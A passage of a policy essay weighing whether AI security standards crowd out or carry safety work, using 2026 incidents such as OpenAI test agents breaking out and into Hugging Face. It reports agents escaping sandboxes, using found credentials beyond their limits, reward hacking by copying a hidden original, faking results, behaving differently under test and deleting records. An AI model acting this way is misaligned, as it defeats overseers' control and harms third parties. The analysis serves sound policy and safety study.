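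OpenAI had separate environments for its tests, so it may well have met the requirement on separation. The standard requires separation to keep non-public training data inside the development environment. OpenAI needed to keep the agents themselves inside, which is a harder problem when they are good at finding flaws. Provision 5.1.2-4 also requires a risk assessment of external components, such as the package service, which another company had made. But an assessment is unlikely to reveal a flaw that even the manufacturer doesn't know about.

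The recommendation to analyse logs probably mattered more than any of the requirements. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight, and no outsider has confirmed it. Staff would also have had to act on the alert, which they didn't do in June.

Provision 5.2.5-1 requires developers to assess the security of models before release. The agents broke into Hugging Face during tests that OpenAI runs partly to decide which safeguards a model needs. The standard also does not cover how to run such tests without endangering other people.

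### The standard from Hugging Face's side

Hugging Face would probably count as a "data custodian" under the standard, because it controls access to data that other people use to build and test models. Provision 5.2.1-4 would then require it to protect sensitive data, including test data, against unauthorised access. That duty would apply whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent, so the vehicle thesis works better for the victim than for the developer.

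The same provision applies to end-users. Some of Hugging Face's customers had left their credentials exposed on the public internet, where the agents found them. Protecting those credentials would have made the attack harder. But the agents also used previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, which the company could have missed while still complying with the standard.

After the break-in, EN 304 223 would have given Hugging Face little claim to help from OpenAI. Its recommendation on helping affected entities relies on contracts with end-users. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, so any contract between them was more likely to set out what Hugging Face owed OpenAI.

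### What no provision covers

OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar conduct more likely. OpenAI found that such attempts to get round limits became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. The more serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents also increased.

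EN 304 223 has several provisions on training data, which help developers detect poisoning, but none covers the behaviour that training rewards. OpenAI's models would still have learned that breaking the rules was rewarded even if their training data had been free of poisoning.

The tasks also contributed. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these were probably impossible. The 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board. No provision requires developers to check that a test can be passed, to give an agent an acceptable way to stop, or to find out whether an agent will respect the limits of its task. The requirement to withstand "AI system failure" might cover the last of these, but only if assessors read "failure" broadly.

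### Whether ordinary security practice is enough

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thinks the companies neglected precautions that the security industry has recommended for years. *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026) argues that basic security measures would probably have prevented the summer's breaches, and that poor monitoring kept developers from detecting most incidents until long afterwards.

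Anthropic's case strongly supports security standards. Someone could have checked the internet connection before the tests began, and the models broke in with simple techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. AISI also recommends standard security measures to other organisations. It caught its own agents through general network monitoring and contained them within about an hour of discovering the incident. But the agents' activity had started three days earlier, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran.

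OpenAI's case supports the EFF less clearly, because its agents combined several unknown flaws to get out. A company can follow good practice and still be vulnerable to such an attack. But OpenAI says that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication remain vital, all of which long predate AI agents. Ordinary incident handling should also have led OpenAI to investigate the June alert more thoroughly.

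The opposing view is that better containment would not fix the underlying cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers escaped test environments, faked results or acted against their users' intentions. A stronger test environment would prevent escapes, but it would not stop an agent from faking results inside it. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, and to be able to run the models and study their training data.

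OpenAI's later experiments offer some support for both sides. When OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that its commercial products use, the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. So a developer can reduce the danger considerably without retraining a model. But these results are preliminary, and a reduction of that size may not be enough when thousands of agents are running. A hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of the 700 agents in the attack, where a single agent found working Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the rest.

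Containment also suits tests better than commercial use. A developer can usually disconnect a test from the internet, but an agent that deals with suppliers or repairs a website for a customer needs access to other people's systems. The EFF is probably right about most of the summer's breaches, especially Anthropic's, but its remedy would help less with agents that need broad access.

### The field agenda of July 2026

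Some AI security specialists already regarded agents as a possible source of attacks. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on structured interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Participants ranked possible projects by importance and cost-effectiveness. Irregular and RAND, an American research institute, led the work, with contributors from the security company Palo Alto Networks, Redwood Research, the Hoover Institution and other organisations.

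The participants rated a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI as most important. Sharing information about threats and incidents came second, and rules for how agents may interact with other systems came third. Mathematical proofs that a system can't take certain dangerous or "unaligned" actions came ninth, followed by a framework for managing the risks of agents. A system can take an unaligned action without an attacker's involvement, so the agenda treats some unintentional harm as a security problem.

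Another project, which ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness, would study how an advanced AI system might attack the infrastructure that hosts it. OpenAI's agents did this when they took over parts of the company's research systems. The project as described would not cover their attack on Hugging Face, which hosted somebody else's data but had no part in running the agents.

The agenda gives the vehicle thesis some support, since people working on AI security chose these subjects without needing to appease a government that disliked the word "safety". But the participants mostly kept to threats involving computer systems, and none of the ten most important projects concerns bias.

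The rankings also warrant some caution because several authors could profit from them. Irregular, whose researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop, sells testing and auditing to AI developers and governments. Specifications for testing by simulated attack ranked second for cost-effectiveness, and auditing protocols ranked seventh for importance. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring agents.

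Gekker and colleagues disclose all of this in detail, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether the method or the recommendations favoured the companies. The top-ranked project, a government deterrence strategy, would bring Irregular little obvious business. But the small group that Gekker and colleagues chose can't show what the whole field thinks. Irregular's part in Anthropic's incidents is another reason for auditors to be independent of the companies that run the tests.

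### Whether standards have changed

Guidance has changed faster than formal standards. At the end of August, IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reported that security experts thought it was still unclear which standards and controls the industry should adopt. By the autumn, the American incident practices, TC260's latest framework and the OWASP AI Exchange all covered agents that break out of their limits.

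The main security standards were written too early to reflect the attack. ETSI adopted the current text of EN 304 223 seven months before the attack. ISO/IEC 27090 came out three months after it, but ISO had registered the final draft in March, and a standard rarely changes much after that stage. The public enquiry on prEN 18282, the draft cybersecurity standard for the EU's AI Act, closed on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The drafters could still consider the case as they review the comments.

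ETSI could close some of the gaps in EN 304 223 with small edits that require log analysis, extend the rule on separate environments to evaluation, and clarify how the standard treats research prototypes. A rule on what training may reward would be much harder to write, because developers often want a model to find shortcuts. OpenAI notes that this makes it hard to tell a clever solution from cheating, and an outside assessor would have the same difficulty.

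## How security framing could displace safety work or carry it

Extending EN 304 223 to cover AI agents that break into systems on their own initiative would take experts, committee time and political support. According to the crowding-out thesis, security work uses up these resources before they can go to safety work. The vehicle thesis is that these resources are most likely to become available for safety requirements through security work.

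### How security work could crowd out safety

The crowding-out thesis rests on four claims:

1. Experts and committee time are scarce.
2. Security work draws on the same supply.
3. Security standards leave out misalignment and societal-scale harm.
4. Officials treat compliance with a security standard as sufficient.

These claims describe two ways safety standards could be harmed. A shortage of people would slow their development. If officials were satisfied with a security certificate, they would stop asking for safety standards, and this could happen even if experts were plentiful.

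Expert time is scarce in the short run. SC 42 reported trouble training editors in 2024, and NIST allowed for respondents with "limited bandwidth" when it asked for comments on agents in January 2026. But the supply of experts can grow more easily than ministers' attention can. Gekker and colleagues wrote their security agenda partly for people who want to enter the field, and some of those people may later work on safety.

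Some evidence suggests that the two fields share people. Redwood Research contributed to the security agenda in July 2026 and, a month later, to METR's investigation of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But Lin and colleagues point out that safety and security use different methods. An engineer who knows when a factory press must stop can't easily write rules on prompt injection. ISO and IEC also assign the two subjects to different subcommittees.

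Britain's renamed AI Security Institute kept its research on loss of control and dropped its work on bias. This looks more like a political decision than the result of a shortage of experts. Security and safety work overlap most on agents and least on bias, so competition for experts should have hurt agent safety most.

The gap in scope is real, at least for societal-scale harm, since neither EN 304 223 nor ISO/IEC 27090 addresses a biased hiring tool that works as designed. Rachovitsa explains that such a gap can sustain itself because American officials favour "demonstrable" risks, and a risk stays speculative if researchers stop studying it before it has been demonstrated. She quotes the director of South Korea's AI safety institute as saying that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear".

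Still, one committee's silence doesn't stop another from acting, and SC 42 published its specification on bias while ETSI was working on security.

### The argument about safety co-option

Khlaaf and West (2025), both of the AI Now Institute, make the most detailed case that officials may accept too little safety, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They start with the risk threshold, the level of risk above which somebody must act. For nuclear power, engineers estimated the risks, and elected representatives and regulators helped decide which ones the public should bear. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who pioneered this kind of analysis, proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

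Nobody has agreed on comparable limits for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have set their own limits and used an arms race with China to justify lower standards. They call this "safety revisionism" because the companies keep the vocabulary of safety engineering but change its meaning.

Their main example is the safety case, traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. AI developers now apply the term to claims such as a model not causing "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a number or specifying a setting. A military official responsible for managing risk might recognise the term and approve a system that has only a "veneer of safety".

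Khlaaf and West show convincingly that the meaning of the terms has shifted, but their evidence about officials is thinner. They cite a Pentagon task force that was supposed to develop a way to evaluate AI models for defence but ended with a unit for rapid experimentation, which has published little about its testing. They don't identify an official who waived safety checks because a product met an AI security standard. EU law also guards against such waivers, since meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements doesn't excuse a manufacturer from the AI Act's rules on accuracy and robustness.

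The paper also supports the crowding-out thesis less fully than its title suggests. Khlaaf and West warn against putting security threats ahead of safety hazards, but they also blame alignment research, which in their view replaced the study of concrete hazards with speculation about what a model intends. So the paper supports the thesis for ordinary malfunctions and harm to civilians, but treats work on misalignment as part of the problem. Khlaaf and West were writing in 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It is now harder to call a model's autonomy speculative, but their complaint about missing limits is still valid.

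### How security standards could carry safety requirements

The vehicle thesis also rests on four claims:

1. Security measures have support that safety measures lack.
2. Some controls, such as permissions, logging and monitoring, serve both purposes.
3. Committees can widen security texts to cover more of safety.
4. Audits and purchasing rules then give the added content force.

The replies to CAISI's 2026 request show that quite different groups will back safety measures presented as security. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, proposes a system for overseeing agents as they run, intervening, and reporting incidents. Researchers at Princeton University argued that an agent can threaten security without being hacked or misaligned, because it often behaves differently when given the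 same task again.

FDD (2026), a Washington national security think tank, answered the same request by describing Russian attempts to poison the information that AI agents read and Chinese attacks on the systems that run government. A government persuaded by that argument might pay for defences against Russia and China but ignore an agent that deletes records by mistake.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) raises the more serious objection that once officials equate AI leadership with national security, a choice that had several reasonable answers becomes a question of national survival, which gives companies a nearly irresistible argument against regulation. OpenAI and Google both used such language in their submissions on the White House's AI Action Plan.

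In the United States, security arguments seem to lead to binding rules on foreign companies more easily than on American ones. Congress turned a ban on DeepSeek into law, while the October 2026 practices for agents that exceed their instructions are voluntary.

The October practices include controls that serve both safety and security. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should give an agent only the access its task requires and let it reach only approved network addresses, through a monitored gateway. They should also plant "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't. All of these controls also work against human intruders. A decoy password in the old file would have exposed the agent that deleted customer records.

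Security and safety overlap less in monitoring. A system designed to detect intruders may miss an authorised program that logs in with a valid password. Japan's AI Safety Institute considers existing incident frameworks inadequate when nobody can observe why an AI system made a decision or control its abnormal behaviour, so it added criteria for whether operators can see what a system is doing and contain it.

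Security agencies have begun to include safety concerns in their guidance. Edwards (2026), in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*, reports that agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand sorted the risks of AI agents into five groups, including behaviour and accountability. TechTarget's *News brief* lists "behavioral misalignment" among the agencies' concerns. The NSA names Britain's NCSC as one of the agencies behind the guidance. It came out 15 months after the British code, which had left safety aside.

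The October practices go further and cover an agent's uninstructed rule-breaking, which they call a "control incident", according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. In a control incident the AI system is the source of the trouble, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a system is the target. The agencies give examples such as unauthorised payments and unauthorised control of physical equipment. They also advise developers to recover from incidents during training in a way that doesn't reinforce the behaviour that led to them. This begins to address what training rewards, which EN 304 223 doesn't cover.

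NIST may add similar material to its general guide on cybersecurity incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST has set no deadline for either.

Drafters can also narrow a text. SC 27 replaced "failures" with "compromises" in the scope of ISO/IEC 27090, and DSIT removed the requirement to test that models perform as intended. But Selgelid and Enemark warn in *Infectious Diseases, Security and Ethics* that the word "security" loses its force if people use it too loosely. If committees put every AI harm under that heading, ministers may stop treating security as urgent.

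The National Law Review article predicts that the voluntary practices will become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, and that the new definitions will shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a NIST workshop in May 2026 identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities. The Vanguard USA also mentions a Senate bill that would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

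The arguments that security framing could displace safety work or carry it are so far predictions and proposals. A bill about "security incidents" might not cover an agent that caused harm without breaching anything, and contracts protect only the companies that sign them. In TechRadar, the Mitiga executive counts roughly 30 incidents that four AI developers disclosed between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party, and many of those parties probably had no contract they could use against the developer.

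### The precedent of HIV/AIDS

Around 2000, some officials and campaigners began to describe AIDS as a threat to international security. Stefan Elbe, a scholar of international relations, examined the possible benefits and harms of this framing.

In an article on AIDS, Elbe argued that recognising the disease's security dimensions would help governments respond on the scale the pandemic required. Armed forces were at high risk of infection and also spread the virus, so involving them could reduce transmission.

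Elbe's *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* weighs the awareness and money that security language could bring against several dangers. The response could move from civil society to military and intelligence organisations with the power to override patients' civil liberties. Help would depend on narrow national interest, and states could put their elites and soldiers first. Calling the disease an overwhelming threat would also work against efforts to normalise how people see it. Elbe concluded that securitization theory couldn't resolve the dilemma, though people who knew about the dangers could reduce some of them.

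His concern about priorities applies most directly to AI. NIST's consortium, for example, still works on bias, but to help intelligence analysts. His concern about who takes over is also relevant, since the NSA helped write the October practices and Chinese companies report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public.

The AIDS precedent is weaker evidence that a security label brings in money. Scholars dispute how far governments treated AIDS as a security issue. President George W. Bush called his 2003 proposal to spend $15 billion over five years fighting the disease "a work of mercy".

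AIDS is a more favourable case than AI for the thesis that security framing can carry broader work, because the same drugs work for soldiers and civilians. Money raised to protect an army can therefore pay for a treatment that also helps civilians. With AI, the remedy depends on the harm, so money spent on one kind of harm may do nothing about another.

### Different answers for different harms

The argument that security framing can carry safety work is most convincing for AI misbehaviour that involves no attacker, because the damage often resembles that of a break-in, which security engineers already know how to limit. Companies also have a commercial reason to care. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* reports that the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, warned that highly capable models can fail unpredictably at basic tasks and cause a chain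 of errors in automated work. The council raised this alongside prompt injection and data poisoning. The argument is less convincing where an agent can do harm with the access it is supposed to have.

The same controls can contain a misaligned model but not correct it. A developer whose model is contained well enough to pass an audit might see less reason to fix its training. Security work would then crowd out safety work through complacency, even if the number of alignment researchers kept growing. But containment also gives researchers time to find the problem, and the UK AI Security Institute funds alignment work directly. Security framing could therefore partly displace work on misalignment and partly support it.

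The claim that security framing crowds out safety work is most plausible for societal-scale harms. Security specialists know about such harms, but security standards offer few remedies for them. For example, NIST published slides by In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies, which list discrimination among unintentional AI incidents, alongside data drift and unauthorised decisions. Mass manipulation is a partial exception to the lack of remedies, as the British institute's research on persuasion shows.

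### Obstacles unrelated to security

Safety standards might have stalled even if nobody had worked on security. To set a limit on harmful behaviour, a committee needs a reliable way to measure the behaviour and agreement on how much of it is acceptable.

Functional safety, which deals with things like the sensor that stops a factory press, has both. Engineers grade a protective function by how often it fails when someone needs it:

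$$\text{risk reduction factor}=\frac{1}{\text{probability of failure on demand}}.$$

In the scale that Khlaaf and West reproduce, the lowest grade allows failure 1% to 10% of the time, and the highest allows 0.001% to 0.01%.

Suppose a company wants its monitor to miss no more than one unauthorised deletion in 1,000, which would put it in the second-highest grade. If the monitor catches every deletion in $n$ independent tests, the company can be 95% confident of meeting the limit once

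$$(1-0.001)^n \leq 0.05,$$

which takes about 3,000 tests. Running them is easy enough. The hard part is making them independent and realistic. In the British institute's tests, one agent left instructions that later agents used, and some models reportedly perform differently when they detect a test. Monitoring after release would help, but NIST (2026) found many gaps and open questions there too, after three workshops and a review of the literature.

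Even good measurements don't settle how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and West say that agreeing on risk thresholds for a technology can take years or decades. Engineers can estimate how often a customer-service agent gives false information, but they have no special authority to decide what rate should require its operator to switch it off.

This explanation fits misalignment well, because there is no accepted test for a model's aims. It fits bias less well, because ETSI and SC 42 have already published methods for measuring or treating it. For the hiring tool, the main things missing are agreement on how large a gap is acceptable and a government willing to enforce that limit.

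Security committees have written standards even though measurement is immature. They can't say how often a defence against prompt injection will fail, so they require precautions such as limited permissions and logs. A safety committee could also require a company to test its hiring tool for bias every year and publish the results, without first agreeing on a pass mark. Political hostility to regulation may explain why governments haven't asked for such rules, and it probably explains why American guidance on misuse has stalled. In the EU, tight deadlines and late standards were enough to delay the high-risk rules.

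### What each explanation predicts

All three explanations are consistent with a shortage of separate safety standards, but they differ on what should happen when something changes.

| Change | Crowding out | Vehicle | Immature measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A committee takes on more security work with the same staff | Its safety projects slow down | Its security texts gain safety provisions | Its safety projects continue at the same pace |
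| A government cuts spending on AI security | Safety work gains people and attention | Safety work loses support | Safety work changes little |
| Researchers develop a reliable test for a safety property | Committees lack the time or official backing to use it | A security standard adopts it first | Safety standards adopt it fairly soon |
| Buyers begin to require security certificates | They ask less about safety | The certificates come to cover unintended behaviour | They still ask about safety but can't compare the answers |

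NIST's revision of its incident guide could provide an early test. If NIST finished Part A but dropped Part B because its staff were busy with attacks, that would be good evidence that security work was crowding out safety work. If NIST published both parts and buyers wrote Part B into their contracts, that would support the view that security framing can carry safety work. A long delay because participants couldn't agree on how to detect a malfunction would suggest that measurement is the obstacle. If Part B covered only agents that exceed their instructions, it would still leave out a hiring tool that does exactly what its buyer asked.
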